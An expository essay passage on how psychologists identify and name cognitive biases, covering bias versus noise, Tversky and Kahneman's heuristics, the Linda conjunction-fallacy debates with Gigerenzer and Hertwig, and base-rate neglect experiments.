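# How psychologists find and name cognitive biases, and what the growing list shows about human and machine error

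## What a cognitive illusion is and how the list grew

A cognitive bias is a systematic difference between people's judgements and a true value or a rule taken as correct. Someone who guesses too high nearly every time shows a bias, but someone who guesses too high about as often as too low is making mistakes that aren't systematic. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman brought the idea into general use in the early 1970s, and researchers have been naming biases ever since. Some of them prefer the term cognitive illusion, which also implies that the bias persists, like a visual illusion, even in people who know about it.

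The number of named biases has grown. Krueger and Funder (2004) printed a table of 42 errors in *Towards a balanced social psychology* and called it partial. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, put the number on Wikipedia's list at "175 or so". Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) reported almost 200 in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. In December 2026 the Wikipedia list had about 245 entries.

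These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Krueger and Funder collected errors that social psychologists had reported, while Wikipedia's editors include much more. About a quarter of the Wikipedia entries concern memory, and many of those are hard to regard as errors. The spacing effect, for example, is that people learn better when they spread their study over time. Childhood amnesia is the scarcity of memories from before the age of four, and it is unclear what rule this breaks. The list also includes the Weber–Fechner law, which describes how people perceive differences in quantity, and selection bias, which is a defect in a statistical sample. Three entries (the subadditivity effect, illusory correlation and negativity bias) appear twice. Some entries describe opposite tendencies, such as optimism bias and pessimism bias.

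Part of the list's growth came from gathering findings made before 1970 under a newer heading. *Timeline of cognitive biases*, a wiki page and so not an authoritative source, dates the spacing effect to 1885, the halo effect (one good trait influencing the judgement of all the others) to 1920, and the Zeigarnik effect (better memory for interrupted tasks) to 1927.

None of these totals shows how large each effect is, how often it occurs outside the laboratory, or whether later studies replicated it. They also leave out an entire kind of error.

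### Bias and noise

Suppose the true value of something is 100 and three people estimate it at 110, 120 and 130. Their average estimate is 120, so their bias is 20. The scatter among their estimates is noise, or unsystematic error, which spreads judgements out without pushing them in one direction.

Statisticians often measure total error by the mean squared error. They square each person's miss and average the squares. Here the misses are 10, 20 and 30, the squares are 100, 400 and 900, and their average is about 467. The squared bias is 400. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error of about 467.

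This always works. Write $t$ for the truth, $x_i$ for each of the $n$ estimates and $m$ for their mean. Each miss splits into two parts,

$$x_i - t = (x_i - m) + (m - t).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(x_i - m)(m - t)$. The distances of the estimates from their own mean add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when one averages over everybody. What remains is

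$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (m - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2,$$

or mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance.

Averaging estimates removes noise but leaves bias unchanged. If the three people pool their estimates and report only the average, 120, the squared error falls from 467 to 400, and what remains is all due to bias. Three other people who estimate 80, 100 and 120 have no bias as a group, but their mean squared error is still about 267. A catalogue of biases, however long, covers only the first term of the equation, so it cannot show how much people err in total.

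It is also easy to mistake one term for the other. Gigerenzer defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgement of a person or group and a true value or norm, and he thinks researchers are too quick to see one. His name for this is the "bias bias": seeing a systematic error where there is only unsystematic error, or no verifiable error at all. (It is, of course, one more named bias.)

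An average can also mislead when the bias is real, because most members of the group may not share it. Krueger and Funder mention a study by Klar and Giladi of the belief that everybody is better than average. Most participants recognised that, on average, people are average. A minority got it wrong, all in the same direction, which pulled the group's mean away from the correct answer.

### From the intuitive statistician to heuristics and biases

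Gigerenzer's definition also includes a norm, which is the true value, or the rule of logic, probability or choice, that a researcher uses to score a judgement as right or wrong. Psychologists had been comparing people's judgements with such norms for years before Tversky and Kahneman, and had mostly concluded that people did well.

The American psychologist Ward Edwards started this research in 1954 with a review that urged his colleagues to test economists' theories of decision in the laboratory. By 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Beach could survey 110 articles reporting more than 160 experiments. Experimenters had asked people to judge the mean or variance of a series of observations, the correlation between two things, or the chance of several events happening together, and to revise their beliefs as evidence came in. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, Peterson and Beach concluded that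 psychologists could base models of how people make inferences on probability theory and statistics. Edwards had already judged in 1961 that a person, or at least a college student, is a fairly good statistician. People's answers moved in the right direction, though not always by the right amount.

This claim was only that people's answers roughly matched those given by statistical formulas. As the psychologist Craig McKenzie points out in his chapter on judgement and decision making in the *Handbook of Cognition* (2005), nobody in the 1960s thought that people estimated a variance by squaring deviations in their heads. Tversky and Kahneman wanted to know what people were doing instead.

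Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people use heuristics, simple rules of thumb that replace a harder calculation. They described three of them in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article in *Science*.

Representativeness is judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In the article's best illustration, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from 50 per cent. A short calculation gives about 55 such days for the smaller hospital and about 25 for the larger. Of the students, 53 said the two would be about the same, 21 chose the larger and 21 chose the smaller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that "60 per cent boys"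 resembles the general population equally well whatever the size of the hospital, so people who judge by resemblance have no reason to consider size.

Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, because it is much easier to search memory by first letter.

The third heuristic, anchoring and adjustment, is starting from some initial number and moving away from it, usually not far enough.

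This article gave rise to the heuristics-and-biases programme, research that infers mental shortcuts from the errors they produce. When Lejarraga and Hertwig checked the Scopus database in August 2020, they found 15,159 citations of the 1974 article and 497 of Peterson and Beach's review, though the two came out only seven years apart. Lejarraga and Hertwig trace much of the reversal in psychologists' opinion to a change in experimental method, from letting people learn by observation to giving them written scenarios. Social psychologists took up the programme early and, according to Krueger and Funder, wrote eight of the 35 contributions to the classic 1982 collection on heuristics and biases and half of the 42 contributions to its 2002 successor. Researchers in medicine, management and law followed. The programme also helped found a new subfield, behavioural economics. Kahneman won the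 Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and the economist Richard Thaler, who had written in 1991 that "mental illusions should be considered the rule rather than the exception", won it in 2017.

Krueger and Funder thought their own field focused too much on errors. They argued that psychologists find it more informative when people violate a norm than when they follow it, and that statistical practice adds to this bias by treating good judgement as the null hypothesis, which an experiment can reject but never confirm. They also complained that the field had accumulated errors that contradict each other. Kruger and Savitsky (2004) replied in the same journal that the charge had some truth but was overstated, and that social psychology was far less preoccupied with problems than its critics supposed. The length of the list doesn't settle the dispute, because a list of biases leaves out studies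 in which people did well.

### How to find a new bias

The usual procedure has hardly changed since 1974, and a puzzle from that year's article illustrates all of it. How many different committees of two could you choose from ten people, and how many of eight?

1. Choose a norm. Here it is a formula from combinatorics, and it gives 45 in both cases, since every choice of eight members is also a choice of two people to leave out.
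2. Write a problem on which intuition departs from the norm. Small committees are easy to picture: anyone can divide ten people into five separate pairs. Nobody can make even two committees of eight without using some people twice.
3. Put the problem to a group and test the average answer against the norm. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.
4. Name the gap. Tversky and Kahneman filed this one under "biases of imaginability".
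5. Propose a mechanism. Theirs was availability: people judge the number of committees by how easily they can construct a few.

The second step matters most for interpreting the length of the list. As McKenzie describes the method, researchers look for situations in which the supposed heuristic predicts one answer and the norm another. Where both predict the same answer, an experiment can't be used to tell them apart, so researchers don't run it. This is a good way to discover how people think, but because the situations are chosen for that disagreement, the share of wrong answers in these experiments is no estimate of the share in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that heuristics are "highly economical and usually effective", but McKenzie, following the psychologist Lola Lopes, observes that their article gives many examples of the errors and none of the effectiveness. He also reports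 that Christensen-Szalanski and Beach found that researchers cited articles demonstrating poor performance more often than articles demonstrating good performance.

In *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) argued that errors are worth studying because they expose the limits of the intellect, often reveal the process behind a judgement, and help to map which statistical principles people find unnatural. They compared this method to studying memory through forgetting. They also knew that it had side effects, and conceded that it had "become a significant part of the message".

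They also warned that a wrong answer is not always an error of judgement. The participant may have misunderstood the question, or the investigator may have misread the answer. They wanted researchers to avoid both treating reasonable answers as mistakes and inventing an excuse for every response. This is sound advice, but they did not say where to draw the line between the two.

Other steps can fail too. The norm may be wrong for the problem, or the proposed mechanism may be too vague to test. Around 1980, several critics called the three heuristics too vague because the theory didn't specify when a person would use which. The result of the third step may also be a fluke, so researchers try to replicate it by repeating the study with new participants. In a 1971 study, Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists still tended to believe that even small samples closely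 resemble the population they come from. These psychologists grossly overestimated how well results from small samples would replicate. The same belief, which is itself on the list of biases, led researchers to run studies that were too small.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Even if a result replicates, it is still unclear whether people lack the ability to get the answer right or merely failed to use it that time. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind can do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions.

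In their 1982 paper, Kahneman and Tversky made a closely related distinction between errors of comprehension, in which people do not recognise the rule they have broken, and errors of application, in which they know and accept the rule but do not apply it.

Their example of the latter comes from squash, in which a game can run to 9 points or to 15. One of the two authors asked many squash players, all with some knowledge of statistics, which length the better player should prefer. Most said it should make no difference. He then argued that the better player should want the longer game, because an unusual result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one. Nearly all of them accepted this at once and admitted their mistake. They already understood that sample size matters but had not thought of a squash game as a sample.

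The undergraduates failed to apply this same principle in the hospital problem, but it would be rash to say that people "lack" it. Kahneman and Tversky make the same point with a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and participants must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. Yet participants who failed this had no difficulty with a rule of the same logical form about whether a sealed letter carries a five-cent stamp. These people do not have the rule if having it means always following it, but if they were blind to it, they should have failed with the letters too. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that formal rules which ignore a problem's content cannot adequately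 describe human reasoning.

They thought several of their own early conclusions had this status. Many adults have no generally valid intuition about sample size or prior probabilities, but it is "simply not the case" that they get every such problem wrong. Others had drawn much harsher conclusions from the same experiments. In 1975, the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida wrote of "bleak implications for human rationality".

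### The analogy with visual illusions

Much of the bleakness came from a comparison at the start of the 1974 article. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because in any scene the more distant objects look less sharp. But it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them when the air is clear. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that judgements of probability work the same way.

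One can take this comparison as evidence of built-in flaws. In their 2008 book on nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards better decisions), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein printed a well-known drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two table tops that look quite different in shape but are the same parallelogram on the page. They take it to show that human judgement is "biased, and predictably so". On this reading a bias, like the table illusion, is universal and more or less incurable. As Gigerenzer sets it out, the political argument that follows is that people's intuitions are systematically biased, education can barely correct them, the resulting mistakes harm people's health and finances, and so governments should steer the public. The claim about education rests mostly on the comparison with illusions.

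Gigerenzer objects that vision researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same drawing. The image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it, so the brain has to infer which scene is most likely. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz called this "unconscious inference". Shepard's tables look different because the visual system treats the lines as furniture standing in a room, which is what such lines nearly always are. The illusion is a by-product of a process that usually interprets scenes correctly. Shepard thought it "next to impossible" to fool a person who can move about freely and look at a well-lit scene with both eyes.

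This second reading is surely correct about vision, but the comparison can't show whether it also holds for judgement. To show that availability resembles good eyesight, somebody would have to measure how often it gives the right answer in ordinary use. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that neither Kahneman and Tversky nor their close collaborators ever investigated the advantages of heuristics empirically. The 1974 article therefore offers no support for the phrase "usually effective", and the pessimists also lack a figure for how often heuristics fail.

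One can check case by case whether an error persists after people learn about it, and the cases differ. Psychologists who conduct selection interviews often feel confident in their predictions even when they know of the extensive research showing that such interviews are fallible, which looks like an illusion. The squash players, however, gave up their answer as soon as they heard the argument, whereas people still see two different tables after measuring them. Kahneman and Tversky also noted in 1982 that people are embarrassed by errors of reasoning but not by visual illusions, because errors of reasoning seem avoidable.

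Some illusions are easier to verify than others. Anyone who doubts that Shepard's table tops match can trace one and lay it over the other. The committee problem can be checked almost as directly, by writing out all 45 pairs. Many other entries on the list can be checked only against a rule of probability or of rational choice, and a researcher must first show that the rule fits the question people thought they were answering.

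## The conjunction fallacy and the dispute over what counts as an error

The conjunction fallacy is a good test of whether a rule fits the question, because the rule is very simple and psychologists still disagree about it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

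Most people pick the feminist bank teller. By the conjunction rule that can't be right, because two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

To see why, imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description. Suppose 5 are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are active feminists. A woman picked at random from the group then has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 4 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. Whatever the numbers, the second chance can't be higher than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If all the tellers were feminists, the two chances would be equal.

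The conjunction rule lets experimenters identify an error without knowing the true probability. Nobody knows how likely Linda, a fictional woman, is to work in a bank, but ranking the conjunction as more likely is inconsistent whatever the answer. Researchers had written around a hundred papers on the fallacy by 2012, according to a count cited in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016). The Linda problem is now so familiar that OpenAI's language model o1, when given an altered version, answered the original, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports.

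### The 1983 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman began with a disguised test. They gave people eight statements about Linda, including that she teaches in an elementary school and that she sells insurance, and asked them to rank the statements from most to least probable. In the direct version, the list included both "bank teller" and the conjunction. In the indirect version, each person saw only one of the two, and the experimenters compared the ranks from different groups. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to break the rule in the indirect version but notice the problem in the direct one. The average ranks were about the same in both.

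They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people obey the rule.

| Direct version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates with no statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
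| Rate each of the two from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each of the two from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics made almost no difference when the two statements appeared with six others, but it helped a lot when people had only those two to rate. The bets were hypothetical, and later studies using real money had conflicting results. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites work by Charness and colleagues in which paying for correct answers lowered the error rate, and another study in which neither payment nor feedback helped unless the experimenters also simplified the problem.

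Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. To check this, they asked another 88 undergraduates to rank the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and 85 per cent put feminist first, feminist bank teller next and bank teller last. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability correlated at 0.98. When they left out the personality sketch and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody followed the rule.

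Resemblance can't explain every case. In one problem, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the causal link between age and heart disease, and the share fell to 29 per cent when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) cites other experiments in which the fallacy is common although resemblance can't be the cause. It proposes instead that people estimate both probabilities roughly correctly but with random error, so the conjunction sometimes comes out higher by chance. That is plausible when the two probabilities are close. But random error that affects both estimates equally can reverse their order at most half the time, so an error rate of 85 per cent must have some further cause.

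### Ruling out misunderstandings

People may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because it appeared alongside "bank teller and feminist". On that reading, 1 of the 100 imagined women would fit the first description and 4 would fit the second, so the popular answer would be correct. Tversky and Kahneman included the rating scale in the table partly for this reason, since people who rate each statement separately have less cause to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists.

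They also asked practising doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked afterwards, 60 confirmed that they had read each symptom as one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

In the case that is hardest to explain away, an experimenter rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Players choose a sequence beforehand and win $25 if it turns up on successive rolls. Two of the choices are red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter wins whenever the longer does, and sometimes when it doesn't. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, which has a more typical share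 of greens. The question didn't use the words "probable" or "and", so misreading those words can't explain the result.

Tversky and Kahneman called such an answer a fallacy if most of the people who gave it would be willing to agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error of thought and should have known better. When 24 doctors heard about their own mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and didn't defend their answers. One student, however, objected, "I thought you only asked for my opinion," even after accepting the rule.

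The same article also reports a way to prevent most of the errors. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher than the first for 65 per cent of students. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent made this error. The share fell to 11 per cent among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

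### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer had emphasized this effect in a 1991 critique, arguing that some well-known illusions disappear when people judge frequencies and that many of the supposed errors did not violate the laws of probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) accused him of arguing against a distorted version of their views in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same issue of the journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

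Kahneman and Tversky's quarrel with Gigerenzer was partly about the standard for judging answers. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so they don't assign a probability to a single event such as Linda's choice of career. Kahneman and Tversky took Gigerenzer to be arguing that nobody can therefore be wrong about Linda, and they called this "normative agnosticism". They wrote that it is surely a mistake to give a 99 per cent chance both to an event and to its opposite, and that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, as most people would agree.

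Gigerenzer thought the right answer depended on the patient. If the man is already close to death, a sensible person may answer "within a week", assuming that the question contrasts the coming week with the rest of the year. Gigerenzer complained that psychologists pick a rule first and add a story afterwards, as if the story made no difference to the right answer. On Kahneman and Tversky's view, people can solve the Linda problem without reading her description, but ordinary readers use it to work out what "probable" means. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth" among the meanings, and Linda is more plausible as a feminist bank teller. Gigerenzer also cited studies in which 20 to 50 per cent of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to exclude feminists, and 10 to 20 per cent seemed to read "and" as "if". *Gigerenzer's normative critique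 of Kahneman and Tversky* supports his account of his own position, which was that norms for single cases exist but researchers had assumed them dogmatically.

He was right that listeners do this, and the risk is general, because Lejarraga and Hertwig found in a review of 604 experiments that written problems have dominated the field since 1974. But his argument applies only to people who were answering a different question, and there is very little to reinterpret in the dice game. Gigerenzer replied that the psychologist Klaus Fiedler had largely removed the dice violations too by asking for frequencies. That shows how to prevent the mistake, but not that choosing the worse bet was sensible.

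Gigerenzer also renewed the older complaint that the heuristics are too vague. Researchers can cite representativeness when people neglect background statistics and anchoring when people rely on them too heavily. Kahneman and Tversky answered that resemblance needs no theoretical definition because experimenters can measure it by asking people, as they had done with Linda. That answer is fair for Linda, where the measured resemblance closely predicts the ranking, but it doesn't help predict which heuristic people will use on a new problem.

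They also disagreed about why frequencies help. Kahneman and Tversky thought that a question about numbers of people makes it easy to see that one group lies inside another. Gigerenzer objected that this only restated the result, as in Molière's joke that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties". But the idea makes a prediction, which is that the frequency wording should help little when people are asked about only one of the groups. Kahneman and Tversky told Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. Among those who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64 per cent obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups each estimated only one of the numbers, and their median answers were 13 to 20 bank tellers and more than 50 feminist bank tellers.

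Gigerenzer found this interesting but did not consider it a fallacy, because no student had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a drug trial can show one drug to be better than another even if no patient takes both. The comparison between groups seems to be sound evidence about how people arrive at their estimates. But Kahneman and Tversky's 1983 paper already partly agreed with Gigerenzer about the name, since it used "fallacy" only for direct comparisons and called the differences between groups "conjunction errors".

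### The adversarial collaboration

Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that the word "and" was causing the apparent error. Someone who says "We invited friends and colleagues to the party" means everybody in either group. On that reading, "bank tellers and active feminists" covers all the tellers plus all the feminists, so a higher number than for bank tellers alone is correct. In Munich, Hertwig had asked groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who saw "and" had asked him which meaning he intended.

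Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of trading further replies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called this a new method of settling disputes, but they acknowledged in their *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already run a similar project with two opponents. The test phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but is hard to read as meaning everybody in either group. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

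Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers, an unrelated category. Hertwig proposed dropping this category for the second experiment. Kahneman then asked for a third experiment, with five extra categories to rank and estimate.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
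|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected the extra categories to matter so much. Kahneman wrote that the second result was "a complete surprise", and acknowledged that the experiments had identified conditions in which something overrides representativeness. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor and probably mattered less in the other two experiments. They agreed that extra categories lead people to make comparisons, which makes the effect more likely.

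They still disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people read a single description carefully but are more inclined to judge by resemblance when they compare several. Hertwig pointed to the top row of the table. Between the second and third experiments, the estimate for "and are" barely changed, but the estimate for plain bank tellers fell by a third, so an experimenter might create or remove the effect by choosing what else to put on the page. That would count against the view that the fallacy is a fixed feature of the mind. The comparison is loose, though, because the second experiment used students in Ohio and the third used students in California, with only about 40 in each group.

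The results were less consistent for a second character, James, a rebellious child of artists. Participants were asked how many people like him are Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The conjunction effect did not appear for James in the first experiment, but it did in the third. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect again for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the theory about "and". FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The Linda problem, the most famous example, therefore replicates, but it is also unusually likely to produce the effect.

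### Guessing instead of estimating

In a newer account, *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that when people don't know an answer, they guess by trading accuracy against informativeness. In their example, a student named Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same offers, 38 per cent went to Yale, 30 per cent to Harvard, 20 per cent to Stanford and 12 per cent to NYU. They observe that "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses, but "not Yale" is a strange one, even though it is more probable than "Yale", at 62 per cent.

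The trade-off between accuracy and specificity explains this. "Not Yale" rules out one of the four schools. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out only one, but has an 88 per cent chance of being true, so "not Yale" is less accurate without being more specific. "Yale" is the most probable guess that names one school, and "Yale or Harvard" is the most probable that names two. How many schools to name depends on how much the guesser values specificity.

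People do seem to guess this way. In experiments that Tadeg Quillien described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2025), participants guessed the colour of a ball from a box. When one colour had nine balls and three others had one each, most people named a single colour. When the numbers were 6, 3, 2 and 1, about half named one colour and half named two. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory fitted these answers fairly well. Other philosophers accept the trade-off but dispute the formula. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's version breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses, and Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, revise it again.

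On this account, people asked about Linda give the better guess, while the experimenter wanted the more probable statement. If 5 in every 100 women are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers, "feminist bank teller" is four-fifths as likely to be true as "bank teller". If the value of a guess is its probability multiplied by how informative it is, "feminist bank teller" is the better guess when it is more than 25% more informative.

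Tversky and Kahneman had considered almost exactly this in 1983, including the multiplication, and rejected it as a full explanation. They doubted that anybody would take a request to rank by probability as a request to rank by informativeness, and pointed out that the fallacy also appears in bets and numerical estimates, where being informative has no advantage. The experiments of 2001 strengthen this second objection, because a participant who must say how many of 100 women are feminist bank tellers has no second statement to choose. Still, Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a preference for informative statements could make the rule harder to notice, since the answer to one question can influence the answer to a related one. Guessing probably explains some of the 85 per cent who choose the conjunction when they see just the two statements, but it explains much less of the results of the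 dice game.

### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a more general objection in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that experiments cannot show human competence in reasoning to be faulty. People defend a rule of reasoning by showing that it agrees with their considered intuitions about particular cases. Psychologists who want to describe human competence must start from those same intuitions, much as linguists work out a grammar from native speakers' sense of which sentences are correct, so the norm and the competence must match. On his view, wrong answers in the laboratory can reveal only a slip, a gap in someone's education or a norm that the experimenter has misapplied.

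The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that agreement with intuition doesn't make a rule correct. Many people believe, even after thinking about it, that a number is due if the dice haven't shown it for many throws. Stich and Richard Nisbett had found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught this as a principle. If people can still believe the gambler's fallacy after careful reflection, then surviving reflection can't be what makes a rule correct. Cohen's defenders could answer that the gambler hasn't reflected enough, but they would then need a standard for "enough" that doesn't come from the gambler's own intuitions.

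The conjunction rule creates a different difficulty for Cohen because people's intuitions about it conflict. They accept that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but they also feel that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65 per cent found the appeal to resemblance more convincing than the valid argument. With the dice game, 76 per cent of a different group endorsed the valid argument. If considered intuition defines competence, people's competence seems to vary with the problem they are given.

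Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a fallacy depends on the people who commit it agreeing that they were wrong, which is close to Cohen's test. Gigerenzer teased them in 1996 that appealing to what most people would accept might put them closer to Cohen than they liked. They had tried to keep their distance from him. The statistician Dennis Lindley believed that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and they replied that they suspected the incoherence went deeper.

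In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) adds that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had shown that even 12-year-olds understand a subset can't be larger than the set containing it. He complains that nobody asked why children grasp a rule that adults supposedly lack. The squash example from 1982 suggests that adults know the rule too, but don't see that a question about Linda's character calls for it.

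Cohen may therefore be right about competence in this case, but that competence does little good if people break the rule when it matters. Stich found it "disquieting to speculate" about how the fallacy affects estimates of the risk of nuclear reactor failures. This was only speculation, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded that their experiments don't give an unbiased estimate of how common the error is.

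## Base-rate neglect and the choice of experimental method

How common an error seems can also depend on how psychologists run the experiment, and the clearest case concerns base rates. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case, such as the share of the population that has a disease. In the 1960s, psychologists concluded that people who receive new evidence don't adjust their estimates far enough from the base rate. In the 1970s, others concluded that people hardly use the base rate at all. This finding, called base-rate neglect, became one of the best-known biases.

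### One problem worked two ways

In an example from Gigerenzer, one person in ten has a disease. A test is positive for 90 per cent of the people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10 per cent of the people who don't (the false positive rate). If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is that person to have the disease?

The norm here is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To use it, divide the probability of being ill and testing positive by the probability of testing positive for any reason:

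$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{(0.9 \times 0.1) + (0.1 \times 0.9)} = 0.5.$$

The answer is one half. Someone who ignores the base rate in effect treats illness and health as equally likely beforehand, and gets 90 per cent.

In an imagined group of 100 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 90 who are well, 9 also test positive. So 18 people test positive, and 9 of them are ill. Counts like these are natural frequencies, the numbers someone would get by tallying cases one at a time. The statement "90 of every 100 ill people and 10 of every 100 healthy people test positive" also uses counts, but they aren't natural frequencies. Scaling both groups to the same size removes the base rate, so the reader has to supply it separately.

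Bayes' rule is shorter when written in odds, which makes the history easier to follow. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 9. A positive result is nine times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by nine, making them 1 to 1.

### Chips, engineers and lawyers

Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to test whether people follow Bayes' rule. One bag held 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other held 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss determined which bag was used, and participants saw 12 chips from it, one at a time. After each chip they estimated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one, and at the end they learned which it was. They repeated the task with other bags, so a few people produced hundreds of estimates.

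Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are therefore $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Edwards's participants revised their estimates in the right direction, and roughly in proportion to the correct answer, but by too little, which he called conservatism.

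Tversky learned about this research as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. When he presented it at a seminar in Jerusalem, Kahneman was sceptical. "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician," Kahneman said later. In 1972 they turned the chips task into a written question that described the whole sample at once and asked for one estimate. They concluded that people are "not Bayesian at all".

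A year later they replaced the chips with people. Participants read short descriptions of five men, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Other participants heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The design is clever because nobody has to know how strongly a description points to engineering. Whatever the description, the odds that the man is an engineer should be more than five times higher in the second group. If a description fits engineers four times as often as lawyers, for example, the probability should be about 63 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second. But participants largely ignored the mix and judged by how well each man matched the stereotype of an engineer.

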